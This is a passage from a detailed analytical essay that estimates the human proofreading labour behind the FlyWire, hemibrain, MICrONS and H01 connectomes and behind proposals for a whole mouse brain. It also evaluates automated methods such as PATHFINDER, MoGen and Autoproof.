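Proofreading took about 28 minutes per neuron in FlyWire, an eighth of the hemibrain's four hours. Part of the difference comes from the length of the neurons, which average 1.07 millimetres of neurite across FlyWire but 2.13 in its central brain. If the hemibrain's neurons were as long as those in FlyWire's central brain, its proofreaders spent about 1.9 hours per millimetre, compared with 0.44 for FlyWire. By this measure, FlyWire was about four times as fast, and the real ratio is probably somewhat higher because the cut neurons in the hemibrain are shorter than this assumes.

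Several factors could explain the rest of the gap. The hemibrain team developed many of its tools during the project, had to correct false merges left by aggressive agglomeration, and brought a few regions to over 80% completeness. The two totals may also count different kinds of time. FlyWire's comes from timed edits, while the hemibrain paper does not explain how its team reached 50 person-years. The Economist describes a team of 50 proofreaders working for a couple of years, which would be about 100 person-years if everyone had worked full-time.

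FlyWire and the male map took almost the same time per neuron, although the male images were better suited to automatic segmentation. Measured by synapses, the male project was about 1.7 times as fast, but this is weak evidence that people worked faster. The two maps attach nearly the same share of their detected synapses, so the difference comes mainly from the number detected, which was 312 million receiving sites in the male map and 130 million in FlyWire. Some of the extra sites are in the nerve cord, and differences in the images and detection software probably account for others.

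### The same images, traced by hand and by machine

FlyWire's proofreaders worked from the same images as the earlier hand tracers, whereas comparisons between projects usually involve a change of both software and microscope. For example, in *Hunger- and thirst-sensing neurons modulate a neuroendocrine network*, researchers traced neurons in these images by hand, or with some help from an early segmentation, and later found all of them in FlyWire.

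Segmentation probably accounts for much of the gain, since the 2019 segmentation alone gave a 5- to 12-fold speedup. But FlyWire also had better alignment, a new editing system and a large, organised workforce.

The table divides several manual baselines by FlyWire's 33 person-years.

| Manual baseline | Person-years | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 2017 estimate | 500 | 15 |
| 11.2 hours for each of 139,255 neurons | 780 | 24 |
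| Hand tracers' 2017 pace over FlyWire's 149 metres | 850 | 26 |
| Jefferis's 2023 estimate | 2,000 | 60 |
| High end of the 2017 estimate | 5,000 | 150 |
| Seung's 2024 estimate | 50,000 | 1,500 |

The best-supported figure is still 850 person-years. The estimate of 2,000 comes from Gregory Jefferis, who helped lead the Cambridge side of FlyWire. *Scientists just used A.I. to map a fruit fly's brain* (Shin, 2023) reports his view that AI had made the work 50 to 100 times as fast. He also co-wrote the 2017 estimate, whose main text gives 2,000 as its upper limit, so the two figures may not be independent.

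A reasonable range for the saving in tracing labour is 15-fold to 60-fold, and the best single estimate is 26-fold. The *CAVE* paper gives a range of 10-fold to 100-fold for proofreading compared with purely manual reconstruction.

### Where the 50,000 person-years came from

Many accounts of FlyWire say that the map would have taken 50,000 person-years without AI. The figure seems to come from Princeton's October 2024 announcement. Princeton Engineering attributes an estimate of almost 50,000 person-years to Seung but gives no calculation. Later accounts, such as the May 2026 online post *FlyWire finished the wiring diagram. The function did not follow*, repeat the number without a source.

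The figure implies about 720 hours per neuron, but experienced tracers had needed 11.2 hours to trace a projection neuron by hand in the same images. An unusually easy sample probably does not explain the difference, because projection neurons are longer than FlyWire's average neuron.

Seung may have been thinking of contouring, in which people outline every neurite in every section. Contouring takes 200 to 400 hours per millimetre, so FlyWire's 149 metres would take 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and including the many loose twigs could bring the total close to 50,000. But tracers had already switched to the much faster skeleton method for large volumes.

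Another possibility is that 50,000 has an extra zero, since it is exactly ten times the high end of the 2017 estimate. Without Seung's calculation, nobody outside the project can tell which explanation is right. Either way, 1,500-fold is not a sound estimate of how much faster FlyWire was than the hand tracing it replaced.

### Work outside the 33 person-years

The 26-fold speedup covers only tracing neurons. FlyWire also avoided marking synapses by hand, which would have taken 770 to 1,160 person-years at the best measured rate. Adding that work to the baseline of 850 person-years gives a total of 1,600 to 2,000, which makes the speedup roughly 50- to 60-fold. The total may count some work twice, because the people who traced neurons by hand in 2017 probably marked some synapses as they went.

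Other omissions make the speedup look larger than it was, including the labour of preparing training data. The best available guide to that labour is the hemibrain's five billion labelled voxels, which amount to about 2,600 cubic micrometres of tissue. At FlyWire's density of wiring, that volume would contain about 22 millimetres of neurite. Drawing all of it by hand would take two to four person-years, or somewhat more with loose twigs included. Princeton Engineering says the AI models learned from the work of Eyewire's players, whose hours are not included in FlyWire's total.

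Engineering probably took much more time than preparing training data. Princeton Engineering's list of contributors includes nine software developers and programmers, besides the researchers who designed the networks. If those nine had worked on FlyWire full-time for five years, they would have added 45 person-years, more than all the proofreading took. Their actual total is probably lower, since several had left by 2024 and some of their software served other projects. Hand tracing also needs software, though less of it.

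The 33 person-years also exclude cell typing. Princeton Engineering says they cover both proofreading and annotation, but Dorkenwald's calculation includes only edits to the segmentation. MRC LMB reports that the Cambridge group made more than 800,000 annotations after most of the proofreading was done. At one minute each, these would have taken about seven person-years, although software can label many similar neurons at once.

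Adding four person-years for training data, 45 for engineering and seven for cell typing raises FlyWire's total from 33 to about 90 person-years and cuts the tracing speedup from 26-fold to about 9-fold. This count is harsh because it assigns to the first brain all the work of building tools that later projects can reuse. Researchers have since used the same editing platform for a fly nerve cord and for cubic-millimetre volumes of mouse and human cortex.

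## 2016 to 2025: a cubic millimetre of mouse and of human cortex

FlyWire took much of its segmentation and proofreading software from MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks), a project that began in 2016 to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex along with the activity of its neurons. According to Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see*, more than 150 researchers at 22 institutions worked on it for nine years, funded mostly by the US intelligence community and the National Institutes of Health. They published the map in April 2025. A year earlier, Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues had described H01, a piece of human cortex of about the same volume, in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*.

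Software segmented nearly all of the tissue in both samples. People have corrected the axons of fewer than 2% of the neurons, so neither map is a finished connectome like FlyWire's.

### The mouse sample

The MICrONS team operated on 31 mice, shortlisted eight, and chose one male for the quality of its recordings and tissue. Researchers at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston recorded the activity of about 76,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched video clips. The Allen Institute in Seattle then cut the piece of cortex they had recorded from into 27,972 sections, each 40 nanometres thick.

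A machine cut the sections, but people watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it began to lose any. Damaged support films still ruined one run of sections, and the knife once bumped and nicked the block. The team left out the first 7,930 sections because of the resulting gaps and reconstructed the remaining 20,000 or so, which span 0.8 millimetres. About 0.1% of those are missing, never two in a row.

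Partway through, the team also had to trim the block and change the knife, which split the volume into two parts containing 35% and 65% of the sections. Software segmented both parts, but Bae and colleagues report proofreading only in the larger one.

The segmentation used an affinity network and joined fragments by mean affinity, as in FlyWire. Another network labelled each voxel as axon, dendrite, cell body, glia or blood vessel, and the software used these labels to block joins that made no sense, such as an axon to a dendrite. The software left areas blank where the images were too badly aligned or several consecutive sections were damaged.

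### The human sample

H01 came from the temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy. Surgeons removed the tissue to reach the hippocampus, the deeper source of her seizures. It looked normal under a light microscope, but Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of the epilepsy or of the drugs used to treat it.

Human cortex is about 3 millimetres thick, and the group wanted all six of its layers. A cube of that size would have needed far more sections than they could image. They therefore took a slab only 0.17 millimetres deep, oriented so that the main dendrites and axons of the pyramidal neurons ran along it. Most neurons lose some of their branches at the slab's faces. Photographing the sections with a microscope that has 61 parallel beams took a full year, according to Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created*.

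| | MICrONS | H01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (mm) | 1.3 × 0.87 × 0.82 | About 3 × 2 × 0.17 |
| Sections | 27,972 cut, about 20,000 used | 5,019 |
| Section thickness (nm) | 40 | 34 |
| Imaging | Five microscopes, six months | 61-beam microscope, one year |
| Image data (petabytes) | 2 | 1.4 |
| Segmentation | Affinity network | Flood-filling |
| Cells of all kinds | Over 200,000 | 57,180 |
| Neurons | 84,035 in the larger part | 16,087 |
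| Detected synapses | 524 million | 150 million |
| Real synapses missed | 11% | 11% of excitatory, 35% of inhibitory |
| False detections | 4% | About 3% |
| Neurons with corrected axons | 1,433 | 104 |

The human sample has far fewer neurons because they are more thinly spread, at about 16,000 per cubic millimetre, a third below an earlier estimate from light microscopy.

In both samples, software found the synapses and assigned their partners without people checking each one. The accuracy figures come from small test sets. For MICrONS, people marked 8,611 synapses in 70 small blocks spread through the volume, and the software assigned the right partners for 98% of a separate set of 191 synapses.

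### Two versions of the human map

Shapson-Coe and colleagues released two agglomerations of H01. One joins fragments more readily than the other, so it has longer neurites but more merge errors. To compare them, the group proofread 104 neurons and counted the corrections each version needed, leaving out dendritic spines.

| Corrections per neuron | Ready to join | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Merge errors | 400 | 257 |
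| Split errors | 238 | 504 |
| Total | 638 | 761 |

The cautious version needs 19% more corrections, but the group used it for all their analyses and as the starting point for public proofreading. They probably chose it because merge errors distort the wiring map more than split errors do.

Nearly all the merge errors arose during agglomeration, when the network joined fragments into neurons. The 104 neurons contained 365,404 fragments from the first segmentation, about 3,500 each, and only 13 of those fragments had a merge error.

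Shapson-Coe and colleagues judged that no single laboratory could proofread the whole sample by hand. They put it on the editing platform that FlyWire uses, where anyone can apply to correct neurons.

### How much of the mouse map people corrected

Descriptions of MICrONS often overstate how much of it people have checked. For example, *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can proofread, describes the dataset as containing about 200,000 proofread neurons. That figure counts cells of every kind, including glia, and people have never corrected most of them.

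By 16 September 2024 the map contained 1,046,656 edits. Some were general repairs to the automatic segmentation, which had merged 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects, including one near a large blood vessel that contained 172 neurons. The team separated almost all of these neurons, which brought the number of individually segmented neurons to 84,035. A program called NEURD made more than 164,000 edits automatically, mostly to remove axons that the segmentation had wrongly attached to other neurites.

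Other edits went into particular neurons that researchers wanted to study:

- 1,433 neurons have proofread axons. The proofreaders removed all the merge errors they could find but extended the axons to very different degrees.
- 85 excitatory neurons have both axon and dendrites corrected to their full extent.
- 1,188 excitatory neurons in a column through the cortex had only their dendrites corrected for the original study of that column.

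Proofreaders later worked on the axons of many neurons in the column, so the counts of 1,433 and 1,188 may overlap. Between 1,433 and 2,621 neurons therefore have at least one part corrected to a stated standard, which is 1.7% to 3.1% of the neurons in the larger part of the volume.

*Proofreading and Data Quality*, on the project's website, MICrONS Explorer, defines the standards. An axon or dendrite is "clean" if a proofreader has searched all of it for merge errors. The synapses on a clean one are correct, but some may be missing. It is "extended" if its split errors have also been repaired, as far as the images allow.

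A proofreader checks every branch point of a dendrite for false joins and, at the higher of two standards, every tip for a missing continuation. Neither standard requires the proofreader to reattach loose spine heads, so even a fully corrected dendrite lacks some of its synapses.

MICrONS Explorer's *Proofreading Strategies* sets out more grades for axons. At the highest, the proofreader follows every branch outwards from the cell body, then returns to each endpoint and tries again to extend it. A lower grade omits the second check. Some axons have only their local branches, because the study they were proofread for cut off anything more than 300 micrometres from the centre of the column. Others have mainly the branches that reach another visual area. Proofreaders stopped extending some axons once they had 100 synapses, which was enough to sample their partners.

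All of these count among the 1,433. Only the highest grade gives a largely complete list of a neuron's partners within the block.

### Hours per neuron

An axon in MICrONS took 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader extending axons makes 400 to 600 a week. At 40 hours a week, each edit takes four to six minutes, and an axon takes 7 to 100 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a figure well within that range, about 40 hours for the local axon of a pyramidal neuron.

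Bae and colleagues do not give the total hours. The roughly 880,000 edits not made by NEURD would take 29 to 44 person-years at the pace for extending axons, or about 10 at FlyWire's average of 79 seconds per edit. The true figure is probably in between, since many edits were simpler than extending an axon. FlyWire used a similar amount of labour to correct 139,255 neurons.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post, attributes a figure of "over 3.5 hours per neuron" to the H01 project. The main text of the H01 paper gives corrections per neuron but no hours.

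The 3.5-hour figure is hard to reconcile with those 638 to 761 corrections, because it would leave a proofreader only 17 to 20 seconds for each, a quarter of the time that FlyWire's proofreaders needed. At FlyWire's pace a neuron in H01 would take 14 to 17 hours, and at the MICrONS pace it would take 43 to 76. The 3.5 hours may cover only part of the work, such as repairing the dendrites or removing the worst merges, so the figure should not be used as the time needed to fully correct a human neuron.

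### Why cortex costs more than the fly

Correcting one excitatory axon in MICrONS took roughly 85 times as long as correcting a whole neuron in FlyWire. The length of the axon explains only part of this difference. Bae and colleagues report that 94 proofread excitatory axons make 69,962 synapses, an average of 744 each. The longest makes 2,483 synapses over 18.9 millimetres, or one every 7.6 micrometres. If all 94 have this spacing, their average length is about 5.7 millimetres. The table uses this length, the 40 hours per axon, and 500 edits a week, the middle of the range.

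| | FlyWire neuron | MICrONS excitatory axon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (mm) | 1.07 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Corrections per mm | 20 | 88 | 4.4 |
| Time per correction | 79 seconds | 4.8 minutes | 3.6 |
| Hours in total | 0.47 | 40 | 85 |

The mouse axon is about five times as long and needs more than four times as many corrections per millimetre, and each correction takes almost four times as long. These ratios are approximate, because the synapse spacing comes from a single axon and the 40 hours from a separate source.

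Thin axons cause many of the extra corrections, because a small flaw in the image can hide one completely. Inhibitory axons are usually a little thicker, and the automatic segmentation captured them more completely than excitatory ones. Some inhibitory axons are also much longer, at up to 32.3 millimetres.

Damaged sections cause many other errors. Only about 20 sections were missing from the part of the mouse volume that the team used, but folds were common, and Bae and colleagues name them as the main source of reconstruction errors. The software could realign the tissue on either side of a fold but could not recover what was inside it. The team deliberately accepted some of this damage. The surface of the brain was uneven, so trimming away all the empty resin above it would have removed part of the upper layers, but leaving resin in place produced more folds. The team also kept the white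 matter below the cortex, despite the risk of more damage, because axons pass through it on their way between areas. As a result, the segmentation is worst near the top and bottom of the block.

Section thickness cannot explain the difference from FlyWire, whose sections were also 40 nanometres thick. It matters more in comparisons with the hemibrain and the male fly, whose images have 8-nanometre voxels.

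Some of the gap reflects MICrONS's stricter standard. FlyWire's proofreaders did not correct most of the twigs. At the highest MICrONS grade, proofreaders checked every end of the axon, and deciding that an axon really stops can take as long as finding where it continues.

Proofreaders can trace only the part of an axon that lies inside the block. Hours per neuron in a cubic millimetre therefore understate the time needed for a complete mouse neuron, whose axon may run across much of the brain. The block also contains many pieces of axon from cells outside it, and a proofreader can correct such a piece perfectly and still not know which neuron it belongs to. In the fly, almost every neurite leads to a cell body or to a nerve at the edge of the brain, which gives the proofreader a clear place to stop.

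The two cortical maps provide little evidence about whether human neurons are harder to correct than mouse neurons. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* notes that the projects prepared and cut the tissue in similar ways but used different kinds of microscope and reconstruction software. Either difference could change the number of errors.

### What automation saved

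For long axons in cortex, the automatic segmentation may have saved no labour. Tracing 5.7 millimetres by hand in webKnossos's flight mode would take about four hours in a single pass and 15 hours in four passes, compared with 40 hours of proofreading. The flight-mode speed was measured on other images, and a single pass leaves many mistakes, so the comparison does not prove that proofreading was slower, but it makes a large saving unlikely.

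By contrast, when the team compared corrected dendrites with the automatic versions, 99% of the synapses that the software had assigned to a neuron as inputs were right. People would need 480,000 hours, or 240 person-years, to make one pass in flight mode over the kilometre or so of dendrite in a cubic millimetre, and the software did nearly all of this work without help. It also found the synapses, which would have taken people at least another 360 person-years.

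Correcting the remaining axons would take much more work than either. The larger part of the mouse volume contains 82,600 neurons without proofread axons. At 40 hours each, correcting them would take about 1,650 person-years, not counting the axons that enter from outside.

### What an uncorrected map can support

An uncorrected map is good enough for many questions about cells. Shapson-Coe and colleagues counted the neurons, glia and blood vessels in H01, measured how the density of synapses varies between layers, and found that glia outnumber neurons two to one. They also identified 876 neurons in the deep layers that have one especially large dendrite at the base. This dendrite points one way in 347 of the cells and the opposite way in 339. Finding this pattern required only the cell bodies and thick dendrites, which the software traces well.

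A dendrite's inputs are also fairly reliable without proofreading. Most merge errors on a dendrite attach a stray piece of thin axon, which has only outgoing synapses and so adds no inputs. Missing synapses are a bigger problem, because they are not a random sample. Many lie on spine heads that the segmentation left detached from their dendrites, and spines mostly receive excitatory synapses. A count from the uncorrected map can therefore make a neuron appear to receive more inhibition, relative to excitation, than it does.

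Axons need correction before anyone can use their outputs, because merges and splits are both common in them. MICrONS Explorer's guide to data quality advises against trusting any connections from an uncorrected axon, however good the receiving dendrites are.

| Axon of the sending neuron | What its list of targets can support |
|---|---|
| Not proofread | Nothing reliable |
| Clean | Correct targets, but possibly a biased sample |
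| Extended | A nearly complete list of targets within the block |

A single corrected axon yields a lot of information because the dendrites around it need no further correction. One corrected neuron in the mouse map makes 1,412 synapses. Of these, 1,053 are on objects with exactly one nucleus, so the software can identify the receiving cell. The other 359 are on detached fragments, mostly spine heads and stretches of dendrite. Across the volume, between 60% and 95% of a corrected axon's output synapses are on an identified cell.

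But few axons have been proofread. The proofread neurons make just over 900,000 synapses onto other identified neurons, about 0.3% of the 337 million synapses in the larger part of the volume. In FlyWire, 42% of detected synapses connect two traced neurons.

Researchers also chose which neurons to proofread for particular studies, so the proofread neurons are not a random sample. Showing that two neurons are not connected requires more checking than showing which types of cell an axon tends to connect to, because one missed branch could contain the connection.

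Even an uncorrected map can help researchers find unusual connections, as H01 did. Software searched it for axons that make many synapses on the same cell. In 96.5% of cases an axon made only one synapse on its target, and in fewer than 0.1% it made four or more. The search also found a pyramidal neuron that appeared to make at least 19 synapses on one nearby inhibitory cell. After people corrected the axon, the count rose to 53. Shapson-Coe and colleagues note that the many splits in the reconstructed axons probably make such connections look weaker than they are.

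Proofreading of the mouse map continues. MICrONS Explorer's *Virtual Observatory of the Cortex* describes a grant-funded service that corrects neurons that outside researchers request. Working by request makes sense because correcting the whole map would take more than a thousand person-years, but the service leaves neurons uncorrected if nobody asks about them.

### The estimate for a whole mouse brain

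In 2023, before either cortical map had appeared in its final form, Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, published its plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. The plan draws on the literature and on interviews with specialists. Asimov Press gives the plan's main figures as $200 million to $300 million for imaging, $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading, 500 petabytes of images and up to 17 years of work. Wellcome itself recommends a target of 10 to 15 years, assuming investment in better technology. It expects a handful of centres to do the imaging and the later work to be spread much more widely.

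E11 Bio (2024), which develops methods for mapping brains, adapted the plan into a schedule with five years for imaging, two for alignment and segmentation, and 7 to 15 for proofreading. Done in sequence, the stages would take up to 22 years, so a total of 17 years requires some of them to overlap. The schedule is not exact. At its rate of $2 billion a year, proofreading alone would cost $14 billion to $30 billion, more than the plan's total.

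The two labour estimates attributed to the plan differ more seriously. Wellcome's web page gives 100,000 person-years, while *NeuroAI for AI Safety* gives 300,000 to 1 million. The table divides the cost of proofreading by each estimate to get the implied pay per person-year. It also divides each estimate by the mouse's 70 million neurons to get the labour per neuron.

| Proofreading (person-years) | Hours per neuron | Cost of proofreading | Implied cost per hour |
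|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.9 | $7 billion to $21 billion | $35 to $105 |
| 300,000 | 8.6 | $7 billion | $12 |
| 1 million | 29 | $21 billion | $10.50 |

The range of 300,000 to 1 million closely fits the cost range if proofreaders earn about $10 an hour, the rate for outsourced work. This suggests that both ranges come from the same calculation. The figure of 100,000 fits only if each hour costs several times as much, which is possible for staff in a wealthy country once the employer's overheads are included.

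The labour in MICrONS also supports the higher range. The mouse neocortex has almost 9 million neurons. At 40 hours each, they would take up to 180,000 person-years, and that covers only the local part of each axon. A total of 100,000 person-years would not be enough for the neocortex, let alone the brain's other 61 million neurons. Most of those are small cells in the cerebellum that may need much less time, so the MICrONS figure does not give a firm total for the whole brain.

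Neither estimate is reliable enough to rule out the other, so the range for a whole mouse brain with 2023 methods is 100,000 to 1 million person-years, with better support for the part above 300,000. Even 300,000 person-years would require 20,000 people working full-time for 15 years.

Google's researchers appear to start from 300,000 person-years as well. In 2026, Google Research announced that training on synthetic neuron shapes had reduced reconstruction errors by 4.4%, and calculated that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If labour falls in proportion to errors, proofreading the whole brain would otherwise take about 3,600 person-years. That is about what remains of 300,000 after the 84-fold reduction in labour that developers of newer automatic methods have reported since the Wellcome plan.

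## 2024 to 2026: machines take over part of the proofreading

The 84-fold reduction comes from PATHFINDER, a system that researchers at Google and Janelia introduced in 2025. It scores the shape that a possible repair would produce, a check that proofreaders do by eye. Around the same time, other groups automated narrower parts of proofreading, and some labelled neurons chemically so that software could tell them apart more easily.

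### How PATHFINDER assembles neurons

A segmentation network works through a small window, so it can build an object that no real neuron resembles, such as an axon that doubles back on itself. A proofreader who turns the object around in three dimensions can often spot the problem quickly. PATHFINDER automates this check with a network called SHAPE. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, describe how it works:

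1. A flood-filling network segments the images cautiously, which leaves most neurons in several pieces.
2. The software lists the ways in which the pieces could fit together.
3. For each possible join, it samples 8,192 points from the surface of the combined piece, all within 10 micrometres of a spot on its centre line. SHAPE uses these points, along with the direction and curvature of the surface at each, to score how plausible the piece is as part of a neuron.
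4. A search compares combinations of joins and looks for the best overall assembly. It rejects shapes that score below a set threshold.

Like earlier flood-filling projects, PATHFINDER segments cautiously and then joins the pieces. It changes the joining step, which caused nearly all the merge errors in H01.

A simplified example shows why the search matters. Suppose damage cuts two axons that run side by side, leaving loose ends P and Q on one side and R and S on the other. SHAPE gives the four possible joins these hypothetical scores:

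| Join | P–R | Q–S | P–S | Q–R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A program that always makes the highest-scoring join first connects P to R. That leaves only Q–S, which falls below a threshold of 0.5, so Q and S stay unconnected. A program that compares whole assemblies finds that the scores for P–S and Q–R add up to 1.45, against 0.90 for the alternative, and that both joins pass the threshold.

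SHAPE learned from a volume of mouse cortex in which people had proofread every neurite. The team used 1,795 axons for training and 263 for validation. They used pieces of these axons as examples of plausible shapes and joined pieces of two different neurites to make implausible ones.

### What the 84-fold figure compares

PATHFINDER's developers tested it on all the axons in the same kind of volume, imaged by combining ion-beam milling with a multi-beam electron microscope. They reported that it made a tenth as many errors as the previous best method and would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as previously estimated.

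When Rieger and colleagues ran PATHFINDER again, its uncorrected output had 0.79 errors per millimetre of axon. Motta and colleagues had estimated 12.8 errors per millimetre in their reconstruction of mouse cortex, after students had spent almost 4,000 hours on it. PATHFINDER's error rate was about one-sixteenth of that, though the tissue was different and the images were better.

A tenfold drop in errors would normally make proofreading about ten times as fast. Part of the remaining factor of eight may come from a larger drop in merge errors, if those take longer to repair. The earlier estimates for a mouse brain may also have been based on a worse segmentation than the best available in 2025.

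Data from MICrONS provide an independent check, and they make a reduction of around 84-fold believable for cortical axons. MICrONS proofreaders made about 88 corrections per millimetre of excitatory axon, 110 times PATHFINDER's error rate. At PATHFINDER's rate, an average MICrONS axon of 5.7 millimetres would contain 4.5 errors. Correcting those would take 6 minutes at FlyWire's pace or 22 minutes at the MICrONS pace, compared with the 40 hours MICrONS proofreaders needed in practice.

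Nobody has measured how much proofreading time PATHFINDER saves. The calculated saving comes from comparing an error rate with an old estimate of labour, and no team has used PATHFINDER to proofread a whole brain. The images were also unusually good, whereas the thicker MICrONS sections were often folded. A whole mouse brain would contain worse patches than one small block. A fair trial would time two groups of proofreaders on the same tissue, one with PATHFINDER and one without.

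The error rate may be slightly too low. Rieger and colleagues describe scoring all the axons in the volume, which would include those used to train SHAPE, but Januszewski and Rieger (2026) say in *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* that the test used axons set aside for testing. The team also chose the threshold that gave the fewest errors in this volume, and a new volume might need a different one.

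Even at this accuracy, few long axons would be free of errors. If errors occur independently, the chance that a 5.7-millimetre axon contains none is exp(−0.79 × 5.7), or about 1%.

### Training on synthetic neurons

SHAPE's accuracy depends on how many proofread examples it can learn from, and these are scarce. Rieger and colleagues therefore built MoGen, a model that generates synthetic pieces of neurons. MoGen learns, through flow matching, to turn a random cloud of points into a realistic shape.

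For each training example, the software takes a random cloud *x*₀ and a real piece of neuron *x*₁, with the same number of points. It moves every point in a straight line from its random start to its place on the neuron. At time *t*, which runs from 0 to 1, the cloud is

*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*) · *x*₀ + *t* · *x*₁.

A point that starts at 2 on an axis and ends at 10 is at 4 when *t* is 0.25, and its velocity is 8 throughout. The network receives the intermediate cloud and the time, and learns to predict each point's velocity, *x*₁ − *x*₀. To make a new shape, the software starts with random points and moves them at the predicted velocities in 100 small steps. The original design often left points floating away from the surface, so the team also gave the network the relative positions of each point's 16 nearest neighbours.

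The team used MoGen to generate only implausible shapes, because a synthetic "good" neuron with a stray fragment would train SHAPE to accept stray fragments. A synthetic bad join with a flaw is usually still a bad join. They replaced various shares of the real bad examples with shapes from a pool of 126 million generated ones, then measured how well SHAPE distinguished good shapes from bad.

| Share of synthetic examples | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
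|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPE's F-score (%) | 93.91 | 93.93 | 94.10 | 94.64 | 93.65 | 93.43 | 66.70 |

With a 10% share, PATHFINDER's error rate fell 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre. According to Januszewski and Rieger, most of the improvement came from fewer merge errors. If merges take longer to repair than splits, the saving in labour could be a little more than 4.4%.

The gain is small enough that chance could account for some of it. The team trained three copies of SHAPE for each condition but ran the full reconstruction only with the median copy, so each error rate comes from a single run. The collapse at 100% synthetic shapes shows that they cannot replace proofread ones, so people will still have to correct some tissue by hand to train the next system.

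### How much work a mouse brain would still need

Rieger and colleagues expect MoGen to save 157 person-years on a mouse brain, roughly three to five times the labour spent on the hemibrain or FlyWire. This is 4.4% of the 3,570 person-years left after an 84-fold reduction from 300,000.

The answer is proportional to the starting estimate, so Wellcome's lower figure of 100,000 person-years gives a third as much.

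| Starting estimate (person-years) | Left after an 84-fold reduction | Saved by MoGen |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,190 | 52 |
| 300,000 | 3,570 | 157 |
| 1 million | 11,900 | 524 |

MoGen's saving also grows if PATHFINDER is less effective, because more proofreading is left to do. If PATHFINDER reduced the original 300,000 person-years only 10-fold, 30,000 would remain and MoGen would save 1,320 of them.

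The errors themselves give a separate estimate of the remaining work:

labour = length of axon × errors per millimetre × time per correction.

Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* gives the total length of the axons in the MICrONS cubic millimetre as 4 kilometres, while smaller samples of cortex suggest about 7. At these densities, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would contain 2,000 to 3,500 kilometres of axon. At 0.7947 errors per millimetre, its reconstruction would contain 1.6 to 2.8 billion errors.

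The time per correction is harder to choose, so the table uses the rates from three earlier projects.

| Time per correction | 2,000 km of axon (person-years) | 3,500 km of axon (person-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 seconds (Motta's students) | 6,400 | 11,200 |
| 79 seconds (FlyWire) | 17,400 | 30,500 |
| 4.8 minutes (MICrONS axons) | 63,600 | 111,000 |

All six results are higher than the 3,570 person-years that follow from Google's calculation, which would allow only 9 to 16 seconds to find and repair each error. At FlyWire's pace, the remaining work would be five to nine times that figure, and MoGen's 4.4% would amount to 770 to 1,340 person-years.

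The two methods disagree mainly because of the starting estimate. That estimate, 300,000 person-years for 2,000 to 3,500 kilometres of axon, works out to 10 to 18 minutes per millimetre, while MICrONS took about 7 hours. PATHFINDER could therefore be 84 times as fast as recent practice in cortex and still leave far more than 3,570 person-years of work.

The error-based estimate has its own weaknesses. It applies the cortex's axon density and error rate to the entire brain, although most mouse neurons are small cells in the cerebellum. It also assumes that proofreaders would fix every axon error. A project could skip breaks that cut off only a few synapses, as FlyWire did, which might remove a large share of the work. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out dendrites and detached spine heads.

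Finding errors could also come to take longer than fixing them. A proofreader meets errors constantly when software makes 20 per millimetre, but at one every 1.3 millimetres, most of the axon is correct. Retracing all 2,000 kilometres in flight mode just to look for mistakes would take about 670,000 person-years. Proofreaders can check a finished shape much faster than that, but saving a lot of time still depends on software that directs them to likely errors.

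Januszewski and Rieger write that reconstructing whole mammalian brains remains far out of reach. Google has started with a small section of mouse brain.

### Choosing which questions people answer

Software directed proofreaders to likely errors before PATHFINDER. In *Guided Proofreading of Automatic Segmentations for Connectomics* (2017), Haehn and colleagues trained a convolutional network to score the boundary between two pieces. A low score for an existing boundary suggested a split error. To find merge errors, the software drew possible boundaries through a single piece and used the same network to check whether any looked real. Novices and experts both reduced errors faster with these suggestions than with an earlier semi-automatic tool.

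*Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea during the mapping of the male fly's nervous system. Proofreaders on that project had answered tens of thousands of yes-or-no questions about whether two neighbouring pieces belonged together. Most projects store such answers only as corrections to the map, but the Autoproof team used 40,000 to train a network and another 20,000 to test it.

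The network receives a cube of image about a micrometre wide, with the two pieces marked. The team also tried adding information that a person might use:

- the overall shape of the two pieces, over a region about 10 micrometres wide
- whether the pieces share the same partners, since two parts of one neuron often do
- the positions of nearby synapses, because a real ending often has a synapse and a false break often does not

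These additions helped only slightly, and most of the accuracy came from the image.

The right answer was "yes", meaning that the pair belonged together, for only 20% of the questions in the test. The network reached at least 90% precision at 90% recall. Out of 1,000 questions, it would therefore select about 200, including 180 of the 200 true joins. A proofreader who checked only the selected questions would make 90% of the joins with 20% of the effort, and could still reject the 20 false ones.

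The 80% saving applies only to this type of question. It does not apply to splitting large merges, which usually takes longer, or to finding where a loose fragment belongs when the software suggests no candidate.

Huang and colleagues then let the software attach loose fragments without human review of each join. The network scored every contact between proofread neurons and about a million unexamined fragments with 10 to 100 synapses each. Proofreaders reviewed 2,000 of the proposed joins, and the team used the results to set a threshold above which it expected fewer than 3% to be wrong. It accepted all 200,000 joins above that threshold. Up to 6,000 of these could therefore be new merge errors, though each involves only a small fragment.

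The joins added 2.4 million receiving sites and 309,000 sending sites to identified neurons. As a result, the share of synapses with both partners identified rose 1.3 percentage points. A proofreader handles about 200 loose fragments a day, so one person would need 1,000 working days, or four years, to handle 200,000 fragments.

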